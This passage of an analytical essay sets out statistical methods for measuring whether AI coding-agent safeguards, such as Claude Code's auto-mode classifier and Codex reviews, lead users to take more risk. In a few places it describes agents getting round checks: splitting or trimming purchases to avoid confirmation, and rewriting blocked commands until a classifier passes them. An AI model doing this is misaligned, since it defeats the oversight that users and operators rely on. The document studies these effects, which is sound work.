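The weaker the safeguard, the more precise the estimate of users' exposure must be. Suppose analysts know the change in exposure to within 10%, about the precision of Microsoft's estimate. If the safeguard stops 80% of harmful actions, the offset share is uncertain by 2.5 percentage points either way. If it stops 50%, the uncertainty is 10 points. If it stops 19%, as auto mode did on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the uncertainty is 43 points, too much to distinguish a small offset from a serious one.

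Lopez Bernal and colleagues also mention strengthening the design by withdrawing the measure to see whether the effect reverses. Few companies would switch off a working safeguard for this, and the result could mislead them. Users who have stopped reading commands may not start again after the safeguard is removed, so it could have changed their behaviour even if the effect doesn't reverse.

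## Thresholds for confirmation, risk scores and spending

A safeguard that reaches every user on the same day may still act on only some of what their agents do. A shopping agent might ask for confirmation only when a purchase costs $100 or more, or a classifier might block only the commands it scores as most dangerous. These cut-offs allow a comparison between actions just below and just above them. A $99 purchase and a $101 purchase are nearly alike, but only the second triggers the safeguard, so if what users do next changes sharply at $100, the safeguard is probably the cause.

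Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, illustrate it with Head Start, an American social programme. In 1965, the 300 or so poorest counties got help applying for its funding. Comparing all of these counties with the rest would have mixed the programme's effect with that of poverty, so researchers compared child mortality in counties just above and just below the cut-off, a poverty rate of about 59.2%.

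### Estimating the jump

Suppose an agent asks for confirmation of every purchase of $100 or more. For each purchase, x is the amount, and y is 1 if a grader rates the user's next task as risky and 0 if not. The usual estimator fits one straight line to the purchases just below the cut-off and another to those just above it:

below: y = a0 + b0 × (x − 100)

above: y = a1 + b1 × (x − 100)

jump = a1 − a0

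Each line minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, with weights that fall steadily to zero at a distance h from the cut-off:

weight = 1 − |x − 100| ÷ h

If h is $20, a $95 purchase gets a weight of 0.75 and an $85 purchase gets 0.25. Purchases more than $20 from the cut-off get zero weight.

In an invented example, the share of risky next tasks rises from 4.0% after an $80 purchase to 4.4% just below $100, jumps 0.8 percentage points to 5.2% at $100, and reaches 5.6% at $120. Comparing the averages on the two sides of $100 would give a larger difference, 1.2 points, because people who spend more also hand over somewhat riskier tasks.

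The distance h is called the bandwidth. A narrow bandwidth leaves few purchases and a noisy estimate, while a wide one includes purchases where a straight line may no longer fit. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend choosing the bandwidth with a formula that minimises the expected squared error, partly because this stops analysts from trying several and keeping the one they like. At that bandwidth the straight lines are still slightly wrong, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true jump only about 80% of the time. A "robust bias-corrected" interval subtracts an estimate of the error caused by the straight lines and is wider to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

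The method needs a lot of data near the cut-off. In the example, it needs about 23,000 independent purchases on each side for a jump of 0.8 points to be two standard errors from zero, even if the purchases are evenly spread and equally weighted. A randomised experiment would need about a quarter as many because it doesn't estimate slopes.

The method requires that nothing else change at the cut-off, but companies often set other rules at round numbers. An employer might also require a receipt from $100 upwards, which could make people more careful. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (Leventer and Nevo, 2024) uses data from other periods to correct for this. If the jump at $100 was already −0.3 points before the agent began asking for confirmation, and the receipt rule's effect has stayed the same, the effect of confirmation is 0.8 + 0.3 =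 1.1 points. Analysts can also run the method on the user's previous task, which the confirmation cannot have affected. A jump there means that the two sides of the cut-off already differed.

### When purchases stop at $99

The greatest threat to the method is that people choose which side of the cut-off to be on. A user who dislikes confirmations can drop an accessory to bring a purchase down to $99, or buy two $95 chairs separately. An agent told to finish without interrupting anyone might do the same without being asked.

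The economist Justin McCrary proposed a test for this in 2008. It estimates the density of cases on each side of the cut-off and checks for a jump. The test can mislead for purchases because shops often charge $99.99. The number of purchases would drop at $100 even if no agent asked for confirmation, so analysts should compare the distribution with the one from before the rule, or with the one for users who aren't subject to it.

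The table gives invented counts for the same users over two equally long periods.

| Amount | Before the rule | With the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80–89.99 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| $90–99.99 | 1,300 | 1,700 | +400 |
| $100–119.99 | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| $120–199.99 | 2,000 | 1,900 | −100 |

Such a pile-up on one side of a cut-off is called bunching. Here 300 purchases have disappeared from above $100 and 400 have appeared below it. A trimmed purchase adds one below the cut-off and a purchase split in half adds two, so

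trimmed + split = 300

trimmed + 2 × split = 400

This gives 200 trimmed purchases and 100 split ones. One in ten of the purchases that should have needed confirmation avoided it. The calculation assumes that nobody abandoned a purchase because of the rule. If some people did, analysts would have to identify the splits directly, for example by looking for two payments to the same shop within a few minutes.

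Without data from before a rule took effect, analysts have to guess what the distribution would have looked like without it. Cattaneo and Titiunik note that bunching methods therefore need extra modelling assumptions.

The bunching is evidence that somebody responded to the safeguard, but they may have been avoiding a nuisance rather than feeling safer. When users cause it, it still belongs in the offset share, because their changed behaviour cancels part of the safeguard's benefit. If the agent causes it unasked, the safeguard is weaker than its designers thought. The user's original request often shows who was responsible. For example, if a user asked for two chairs in one order and the agent made two payments, the user did not ask for the split.

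Bunching also biases the estimate of the jump. In the table, 400 of the 1,700 purchases just below $100 come from people avoiding confirmation. Suppose 10% of the next tasks after those purchases are risky, compared with 4.4% after the other 1,300. The risky share just below the cut-off becomes 5.7%, and the estimated jump changes from +0.8 to −0.5 percentage points, which would wrongly suggest that confirming a purchase makes people more careful.

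Analysts sometimes drop the cases closest to the cut-off, which leaves a "donut hole" in the data. Here they would have to drop everything from $90 to $120 and extend both lines across the gap, so the answer would depend heavily on the lines being straight. It is better for a company to prevent the sorting, either by keeping the cut-off secret or by choosing at random which purchases between $80 and $120 need confirmation. Cattaneo and Titiunik mention the random option as a "tie-breaker" design, which creates a randomized experiment within that range.

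### Cut-offs on a risk score

A classifier's cut-off is a more promising threshold to study than a price, because users can hardly aim for a score they never see. The closest precedent is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which studied 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one score, and deleted those above a higher score and warned the writer.

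For each user, the study took the first comment within 0.05 of a cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. Crossing the cut-off did not settle a comment's fate, because readers' reports and other systems could also remove or spare it. Statisticians call such a design fuzzy and divide one jump by another:

effect = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the chance of deletion

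Among users with no recent violations, deleting a comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the cut-off. Users whose comment was deleted also posted 4.6 fewer comments, against an average of 13. After 28 days the fall in posting was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the fall in rule-breaking remained. Hiding comments had no significant effect, perhaps because many writers never noticed. McCrary's test showed no sign of sorting around the cut-off, and the same analysis of behaviour before the comment showed no significant jumps there.

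I expect users to respond less strongly to a blocked agent action. Facebook punished users for something they had written, while a classifier in a coding agent usually blocks an action the agent initiated. The block may even reassure the user that the safeguard works.

Existing agent classifiers are also hard to study this way. The fast yes-or-no filter in Claude Code's auto mode, like any language model, assigns a probability to each answer, which Anthropic could log as a score. But crossing the filter's cut-off usually only triggers a slower check. In Anthropic's test, only about one in 20 of the benign actions that the filter flagged ended up blocked. To estimate the effect of a block, the jump in the outcome at the cut-off is divided by the jump in the probability of a block. If the probability jumps by only 0.05, the estimate's standard error is 20 times that of the jump in the outcome.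 According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex sorts actions into low, medium, high and critical risk, which is too coarse to identify actions that fall just below the cut-off for high risk.

Agents can also sort themselves around a cut-off that their users cannot see. If a classifier blocks a command and the agent rewrites it until it passes, the scores of the final versions will cluster just below the cut-off. Analysts should therefore use the score of the first attempt.

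Analysts need to know which cut-off applied when each decision was made. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness*, studied a tool that highlights possibly damaging edits to Wikipedia in 23 languages. Its cut-offs differed between languages and changed over time, so the researchers had to reconstruct the one in force for each edit from old settings, models and server logs. An agent company can avoid this work by logging the score, classifier version and cut-off with every decision.

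The Wikipedia study measured whether another editor undid an edit within 48 hours, which is close to the review behaviour that matters for agents. A jump in such an outcome could occur because reviewers look harder at flagged items or because they relax about unflagged ones. Only the second would be risk compensation, and telling the two apart requires data on similar items from before the flags existed.

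### Counting denials

Claude Code and Codex both have a cut-off based on a count. Claude Code switches back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that approving the prompted action returns the session to auto mode, so the change may last only one prompt. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total keeps growing until it reaches its own limit.

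Sessions that stopped at two blocks may differ greatly from those that reached three, and a count has no values in between that would allow a closer comparison. Cattaneo and Titiunik warn that when a score takes only a few values, fitting lines to it relies on assumptions about its shape that can't be checked against the data.

If a confirmation prompt appears after three blocks in a row, the agent's own retries can add bias to a comparison of sessions just below and just above that threshold. Suppose 1,000 sessions each have at least one block, and 100 of them involve risky work. After a block, the agent tries something else and is blocked again 70% of the time in risky sessions and 10% of the time in the others. The first run of blocks then ends at two in 21 risky sessions and 81 others, and reaches three in 49 risky sessions and nine others. The risky share rises from 21% to 84% before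 any user has responded to anything, so even if the prompt has no effect, users who see it will seem to delegate riskier work.

The limit of 20 blocks is less coarse, since sessions with 19 and 20 blocks are more alike, but few sessions reach it. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an ordinary session would need about 5,000 benign actions to reach 20 blocks.

OpenAI's Codex likewise interrupts the agent after three denials in a row. After each denial, Codex instructs the agent to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. An agent that asks after two denials doesn't trigger the interruption, so the number of interruptions depends on how persistent the model is and can change with the next model. It also depends on the settings. Vaughan reads frequent interruptions as a sign that the sandbox is too restrictive for the user's normal work.

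Claude Code's non-interactive runs offer a partial check because they have nobody to prompt, and under the current rules the agent continues after the third block. If the user's later tasks are also riskier after these runs reach three blocks, the agent's retries or the type of work must be responsible. Analysts should leave out older runs, because Anthropic originally ended them at the third block.

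Randomising the limit would be much better. For example, half of all sessions could return to manual approval after two consecutive blocks and the other half after four. Chance alone would then determine which sessions get an approval prompt after a second consecutive block. Customers cannot change the limits, so Anthropic would have to run this test.

### Meeting a safeguard and knowing about it

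All these designs measure how encountering a safeguard affects a person's next decisions. Risk compensation comes mostly from knowing that the safeguard exists, and people on both sides of the cut-off know that. If every user started delegating twice as many purchases when the $100 rule took effect, the jump at $100 could still be zero. A zero jump is therefore weak evidence against risk compensation. The estimate also applies only near the cut-off, as *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025) stresses for medical cut-offs. How people react to confirming a $100 purchase may reveal little about how they would treat a $5,000 one.

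The choice of outcome can bring the estimate closer to measuring risk compensation. Purchase approval is a poor outcome because only users on one side of the threshold had to approve anything. The risk of the user's next requested task is better, provided the grader cannot see what happened in the previous task and analysts exclude tasks that only finish the interrupted work. Analysts could also use new permission grants over the following week or the number of tasks the user delegates, including users who delegate none.

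Analysts can improve the comparison further by studying each user's first encounter. Someone who has never seen the classifier block anything may have doubted that it works until the first block. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include a block, so a user might go about ten sessions before seeing one. Using first encounters also keeps earlier ones from affecting the comparison, since a regular user will be above the cut-off at some times and below it at others.

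### Launch dates as cut-offs

Some analysts treat time as the score and the launch date as the cut-off, a practice that the economists Hausman and Rapson examined in 2018. This design does capture the effect of knowing about the safeguard, because everyone learns of it at about the same time. But Cattaneo and Titiunik find the design hard to reconcile with ordinary regression discontinuity, and I think analysts should treat it as a launch-date time series, with all the forecasting problems described earlier.

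With a price cut-off, a company can collect more purchases near $100 by waiting, but the number of days near a date cut-off such as 14 August is fixed. To get enough data, analysts have to include weeks or months on either side, when seasons and new models also affect behaviour. McCrary's test looks for bunching at the cut-off, but days arrive at the same rate whatever users do. The test would therefore miss a user who postpones a risky migration until rollback arrives, even though that user has sorted across the cut-off just like a buyer who stops at $99.

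## Users who choose the safeguard

Many safeguards are optional, and the users who switch one on already differ from those who don't before it has any effect. Statisticians call this self-selection. Depending on who switches the safeguard on, self-selection can hide a real offset or create the appearance of one.

When cautious users are the ones who adopt a safeguard, comparing them with other users can hide risk compensation. In a hypothetical example, 3.0% of cautious users' tasks are risky, compared with 4.0% for everyone else, and only the cautious users switch on a new sandbox. Because they feel safer, they hand over more risky tasks, and the risky share of their tasks rises to 3.6%. An analyst who compares the two groups after the launch finds that this share is 0.4 percentage points lower among sandbox users, even though the sandbox raised it by 0.6 points.

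Users who turn on a safeguard because they are planning risky work can make an offset appear where there is none. For example, a developer may turn on rollback because they are about to migrate a live database. Their tasks become riskier after the switch, but the migration would have happened anyway. Comparing users with their own past corrects for stable habits such as caution, but not for a plan that prompts both the switch and the risky work. If the risk falls back once the migration is over, that would suggest the plan explains the increase.

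Users can also choose a safeguard session by session. In Claude Code, a keyboard shortcut changes the permission mode, so the same person may use auto mode for routine edits and approve each action when working on a live system. Differences between that person's sessions in the two modes would mostly reflect the kind of work being done.

### The mode a user comes from

Users can switch to auto mode from manual approval or from bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. Those who switch from bypass mode gain the classifier without losing any prompts. Anthropic called auto mode "a substantial improvement" for people who skip permissions but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully.

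The table shows how many of 100 harmful actions would get through before and after a switch to auto mode. It uses Anthropic's 17% miss rate and assumes that users in auto mode catch nothing themselves.

| Before the switch | Got through before | Get through in auto mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | 100 | 17 | −83% |
| Manual approval, catching 15% | 85 | 17 | −80% |
| Manual approval, catching 90% | 10 | 17 | +70% |

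The 70% rise for careful reviewers is a mechanical effect rather than risk compensation, because without the prompts they no longer catch harmful actions. They have no benefit to cancel, whereas a former bypass user would have to take on 5.9 times as much risk to cancel the benefit, and a reviewer who caught 15% of harmful actions would have to take on 5 times as much.

The mode users switch from also affects the behavioural signals. Suppose the auto-approve rate (here, the share of actions that run without a person's approval) was 100% in bypass mode and 70% with manual approval, and is close to 100% in auto mode. If 80% of the people who switch to auto mode come from bypass mode and the rest from manual approval, their average rate rises by about 6 points. If only 20% come from bypass mode, it rises by about 24 points. Analysts should therefore record each user's mode in the weeks before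 the switch and estimate the change separately for each starting mode.

Even this record is imperfect. Many users in manual mode had rules that let the agent run almost any code, so for shell commands they were already close to bypass mode. Others might soon have switched to bypass mode. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely, and Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users switching to its Full Access mode out of the same frustration. The relevant comparison is with the mode each person would have used without the safeguard, which analysts need a control group to estimate.

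### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

These problems all affect Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. In that comparison, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for each action. The gap between the modes appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

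To get from flagged sessions to all sessions, an analyst needs to know how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Leaving aside any harm the pipeline missed,

share of all sessions with serious harm = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

Anthropic did not publish the share flagged, so the first two columns below are invented.

| Manual sessions flagged | Auto mode sessions flagged | Harmful per 100,000 manual sessions | Harmful per 100,000 auto mode sessions |
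|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 63 | 24 |
| 1.0% | 2.6% | 63 | 62 |
| 1.0% | 0.5% | 63 | 12 |

The same published percentages could therefore mean that auto mode sessions were much safer or no safer. The pipeline could easily flag the two modes at different rates. If it flags sessions where the agent attempted something dangerous, it will include auto mode sessions where the classifier blocked the attempt. Those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage.

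Users also chose their own modes. Auto mode was still a preview, so its users in this sample were early adopters. Anthropic still recommends manual review when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow this advice do their most dangerous work with manual approval, which puts more of the serious harm in the manual group.

Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, whatever the mode. Live systems would then have to make up 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions to produce Anthropic's two percentages. That is a large difference, so the type of work probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

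Because accounts must consent to share their data, the figures describe only those that agreed. Companies with confidential code may be less willing to share their data and may also have more to lose from a mistake. The comparison may therefore not hold for accounts that didn't agree, even if it is fair for those that did.

A rate per flagged session doesn't measure users' total exposure to harm either. It counts a session once whether the agent did one harmful thing or ten, and it doesn't account for how many sessions each person runs. If auto mode users had more than 2.6 times as many flagged sessions a week as manual users, they would have more sessions with serious harm each week, despite the lower percentage.

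Excluding harm that users explicitly requested could also favour auto mode. The classifier treats anything the user has not authorised as unauthorised, so users have a reason to spell out permissions in advance. If someone writes "drop the old customer tables" and a live service turns out to need them, the harm counts as requested and is not included in the 2.4%.

Unrequested serious harm was less common in the flagged auto mode sessions. The study with hired testers supports the same conclusion and avoids self-selection, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. Together, these results are fair evidence that auto mode stops more dangerous actions than a typical reviewer does, but they don't measure the offset. The 2.4% already includes the effect of any extra risk that auto mode users took, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the classifier's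 blocks.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users ship 25% more pull requests, and that whole difference could also arise because busier developers choose auto mode. Suppose busy developers ship 12 pull requests a week and others ship eight, whatever mode they use. If busy developers make up 75% of auto mode users and 20% of the rest, the averages are 11 and 8.8, a difference of exactly 25%. Auto mode users are more productive on average, but the reported difference doesn't establish that the mode is the cause. If the mode does increase output, some of the extra output could also mean extra exposure to harm.

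Repeating these comparisons now would involve a different kind of selection, because auto mode is the default on every plan and the unusual users are those who switch it off.

### How much developers differ

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The other 70.3% includes measurement error and the way each developer varies autonomy from one activity to another. Two groups of users who do the same kinds of work could therefore give their agents very different amounts of autonomy.

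It is also hard to guess which way self-selection will bias a comparison. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This is the opposite of what one might expect, and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

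Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with more care. They compared autonomy in the 11 activities with how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.43. Autonomy had no significant link with the use of safeguards in any of 110 pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of "compensation", by which they mean taking more care to make up for greater autonomy, the reverse of risk compensation.

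These results don't estimate the offset. The survey questioned developers once and did not follow them as they gained a safeguard, so it can't show what they would have done without one. It also relied on self-reported behaviour and recruited respondents through social media and a paid survey panel.

The lack of a link with safeguards is also weak evidence. With about 200 people, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so the survey could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1. Two opposite tendencies could also cancel out. Cautious developers may use more safeguards and grant less autonomy, while having safeguards may lead developers to grant more autonomy.

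Developers' answers to an open-ended question about what would make them grant more autonomy come closer to showing risk compensation. In 34% of the 175 answers, developers asked for limits on the agent, such as permissions and protection for sensitive data, and in 19% they asked for ways to contain or undo damage, such as sandboxes and rollback. These developers expect to grant more autonomy when they are better protected, but the question encouraged such answers, and people don't always act as they expect to.

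### Selection inside an experiment

Randomisation doesn't remove self-selection if people can decide what enters the experiment. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in a study of developers' productivity that began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). The 57 participants submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

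More developers declined to take part than in METR's earlier study because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) for the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier study, and by an estimated 4% (from 15% shorter to 9% longer) for the 47 new developers. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were likely to be those that AI helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this with an estimated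 speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks.

If users hold back a task before it is randomly assigned to a group, the comparison of the remaining tasks is still fair, though those tasks are no longer typical. Dropping a task after assignment is worse because the finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be alike. In METR's study, one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

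A trial of rollback could fail in the same way. If users had to do randomly chosen tasks without rollback, many would keep their database migrations out of the trial. The trial would then miss the tasks where compensation is most likely and would probably underestimate the offset. METR is considering randomising developers instead of tasks, which would make it harder to hold back particular tasks but might deter more people from joining. A company with telemetry can avoid recruitment by randomising all eligible users and counting everything they do from the day of assignment.

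### Randomising the default or an invitation

Users have less reason to avoid an experiment if nobody has to go without the safeguard. In an encouragement design, everyone can use the safeguard, and the company randomises only a nudge towards it, such as an invitation or a default setting that users can change. Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* recommends this for features already released to everyone. *Experimental Design for Product Launches with Collaborative User Networks* (Kala and Wong, 2026) describes a version at Airbnb, where randomly chosen teams of hosts see prompts to try a new feature and the other teams can still opt in.

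The nudge serves as an instrument, meaning something that changes take-up, is unrelated to users' existing habits and affects the outcome only through take-up. Cohen and Einav used seat-belt laws in this way, although nobody had assigned the laws at random. The calculation is the same as for a fuzzy cut-off:

effect on users the nudge moves = difference in outcome ÷ difference in take-up

In an invented example, a company makes a sandbox the default for a random half of its users. In that half 70% use the sandbox, compared with 30% in the other half, where people have to switch it on themselves. The share of requested tasks that are risky is 0.14 percentage points higher in the half with the default. The effect is therefore

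0.14 ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.35 percentage points

The division works because the default changes the setting for only some people. About 30% would use the sandbox either way, and another 30% would never use it. If the default doesn't affect how these two groups behave, the whole 0.14 points must come from the remaining 40%, an average of 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35 points per person in that group. This assumes that nobody would turn the sandbox on when it is optional but off when it is the default.

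If 3.5% of those people's tasks would otherwise have been risky, a rise of 0.35 percentage points is a 10% increase in exposure. If the sandbox stops 80% of harmful actions, that increase would cancel only 2.5% of the engineering effect.

Dividing by 0.40 also multiplies the standard error by 2.5, so the company needs about six times as many users as it would if everyone followed their assignment. Defaults usually change more users' choices than invitations do, so an experiment that varies the default usually needs fewer users.

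*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at an electricity company in Sacramento, which randomly chose whether to invite households to join new price plans or enrol them by default. The plans charged more at peak times. About 20% of households joined when invited, but more than 95% initially stayed when enrolled by default. On the days with the highest prices, households that would join by choice cut their peak use 2.7 times as much as those that were in the plan only because of the default. In the second summer, the first group's response weakened, while the second group's grew.

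Volunteers' responses to a safeguard may therefore be a poor guide to how people will respond when it becomes the default. A trial of a few weeks may also be too short to show how the passive users respond.

### When the notice changes behaviour

The estimate depends on the exclusion assumption, that the nudge affects behaviour only by changing who uses the safeguard. Spotify says this is often the hardest assumption to defend, especially when the nudge is intrusive. Kala and Wong find it generally plausible for product launches. It is less plausible for a safeguard, because the nudge tells people about their safety and the outcome is how much risk they take.

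For example, someone who declined Claude Code's August offer to switch to auto mode might have read the remaining prompts less carefully after learning that Anthropic trusted a classifier to do the job. Others might have become more careful because the offer reminded them of the danger.

Suppose, in the sandbox example, that the notice raises the risky share by 0.05 points among the 60% of users whose setting doesn't change. They then contribute 0.03 of the 0.14 points. The other 0.11 comes from the 40% whose setting the default changed, so the effect on them is 0.11 ÷ 0.40 = 0.28 points instead of 0.35. The error is much larger when the default changes fewer users' settings. If it changed the setting for only 4% of users, the same reaction among the other 96% would inflate the estimate by 1.2 points.

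Fowlie and colleagues tested the assumption. The electricity company had invited another group of households to join but delayed the new prices until 2014, after the study ended. Those that enrolled cut their peak use in 2012 and 2013, even though their prices had not changed. In a survey, households in this group were much more likely than the control group to wrongly believe they were already on the new plan. Users who have heard about a sandbox could likewise take more risks before it protects them.

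A company can avoid most of this problem by showing both groups the same notice, which describes the safeguard and explains how to turn it on or off, and randomising only the starting setting. Any effect of the notice on people who would keep the same setting either way then cancels out. If the notices have to differ, the 0.14 points is still a valid estimate of the combined effect of changing the default and announcing it, which is what the company needs to know when deciding whether to do both for everyone.

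## Separating the safeguard from model upgrades

A new model released during a randomised trial reaches both groups, so it cannot by itself create a difference between them. Without randomisation, a model upgrade is one of the hardest confounds to remove, because a better model gives users a good reason to hand over riskier work, and companies often release models and safeguards together.

On 29 September 2025, Claude Code gained a new default model, Sonnet 4.5, and checkpoints, which save the code before each of the agent's edits so that users can roll it back (Anthropic, *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously*, 2025). Anthropic said that checkpoints let users pursue "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Anthropic released another model, Opus 4.7, on 16 April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). The same day, it extended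 auto mode to Max subscribers and raised the amount of reasoning Claude Code does by default (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4.7*).

### What a better model changes

A better model can change every term in the harm formula:

- **N, the number of actions.** *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) models a developer who weighs an agent's competence against the cost of checking its work and the errors that remain. Competence rises with the model's capability, so a better model can increase delegation without any safeguard.
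- **q, the irreversibility mix.** Users told Anthropic that they could hand Opus 4.7 their hardest coding work, which had previously needed close supervision. The model also follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, so an old prompt may lead to different actions.
- **m, the chance of harm.** More capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, as Anthropic notes, so m could rise or fall.
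- **s, the safeguard's catch rate.** Auto mode's classifier is itself a model, and in March 2026 it ran on Sonnet 4.6. Replacing that model could change s even if the agent stayed the same. Anthropic also strengthened the classifier after outside testers attacked it, which cut its miss rate on their synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.
- **u, the user's catch rate.** Users may check less because the agent needs less correction. They may also miss more while checking just as carefully, because better models write more complicated commands.

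The severity of mistakes can change too. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%, based on what similar freelance jobs pay. A mistake in more valuable work may do more harm, although such work is not always more dangerous.

Suppose a new model halves m, and users respond by doubling the irreversibility mix. Expected harm stays the same, so the riskier delegation is reasonable. If a safeguard that stops 80% of harmful actions launched the same week, an analyst who looked only at the mix would report an offset share of 25%, although nobody had responded to the safeguard. If users had instead doubled the mix because of the safeguard, an analyst who looked only at harm would report no offset, because the fall in m would cancel the added harm from the riskier mix.

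To avoid both errors, analysts should use the new model throughout the offset calculation. "H before" should be the harm users would experience with the new model and no safeguard.

### Turn durations and interventions at Anthropic

Anthropic has published some evidence on whether users' behaviour follows model releases. It measured turn duration, which is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

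The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if capability were the only cause, the rise would have come in jumps at each launch, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

The smooth line is weak evidence for these causes, though they are plausible. Better models would produce sudden jumps only if users switched to them at once and immediately changed what they delegated. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a slower response at 500 companies that used Cursor from July 2025 to March 2026. Developers first used better models for more work of the same complexity, and began to delegate more complex tasks after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, high-complexity messages increased by 68% and low-complexity ones by 22%.

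A delay like this can produce a smooth line. Suppose two models come out eight weeks apart, each eventually adds 10 minutes to the longest turns, and users adjust evenly over the eight weeks after each release. The line then rises by 1.25 minutes a week for 16 weeks, from 25 minutes to 45, even though better models caused the whole increase. The actual release schedule was roughly similar, with Sonnet 4.5 in late September and Opus 4.5 in November. The programmer Willison (2026) felt that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had crossed "an invisible capability line", yet Anthropic's chart has no jump there. The chart plots seven-day averages, but averaging would spread a jump over only a week.

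Changes to the product also make the chart harder to interpret. Checkpoints arrived at the start of the period, so some of the increase could be risk compensation. A fast mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times faster, which would shorten 45 minutes of pure output to 18 with no change in the task. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. The AI newsletter Latent Space reads the chart as rebounding with the release of Opus 4.6, which would suggest that capability did matter.

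Anthropic could test these explanations by plotting turn length against time since each user switched to a new model. If users gradually learn what a model can do, their turns should lengthen over the weeks after they switch, whatever the calendar date. If product changes or general trust are responsible, turns should also lengthen among people who stay on an old model. Measuring turns by amount of output instead of minutes would remove most of the effect of model speed.

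A sudden jump would not prove that a new model caused it. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month, and connects this with the release of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But a new default or safeguard could produce a similar jump. For example, Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says that the company's sandbox lets commands run automatically, with fewer interactions.

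Anthropic's data on its own staff have a similar ambiguity. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Suppose a session originally contained nine mistakes, of which users corrected 60%, or 5.4. Interventions would fall to 3.3 if the agent made only 5.5 mistakes and users still corrected 60% of them, or if it still made nine and users corrected only 37%.

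The higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention count covers all sessions. To settle the question, people would have to label the mistakes in a sample of sessions from both periods and calculate what share the users corrected.

### Crossing the model with the safeguard

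A factorial test randomises the model and the safeguard separately, as the two-by-two test does with a safeguard and its announcement. In this invented example, the outcome is the share of requested tasks that a grader rates as risky.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| New model | 3.6% | 4.4% |

The corresponding regression is

Y = β0 + β1 × M + β2 × G + β3 × M × G + error

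where M is 1 for users assigned the new model and G is 1 for users assigned the safeguard. The coefficients are:

- β0 = 3.0%, the risky share with neither.
- β1 = 0.6 points, the effect of the new model without the safeguard.
- β2 = 0.3 points, the effect of the safeguard with the old model.
- β3 = 4.4 − 3.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.5 points, the interaction, or the extra response when users have both.

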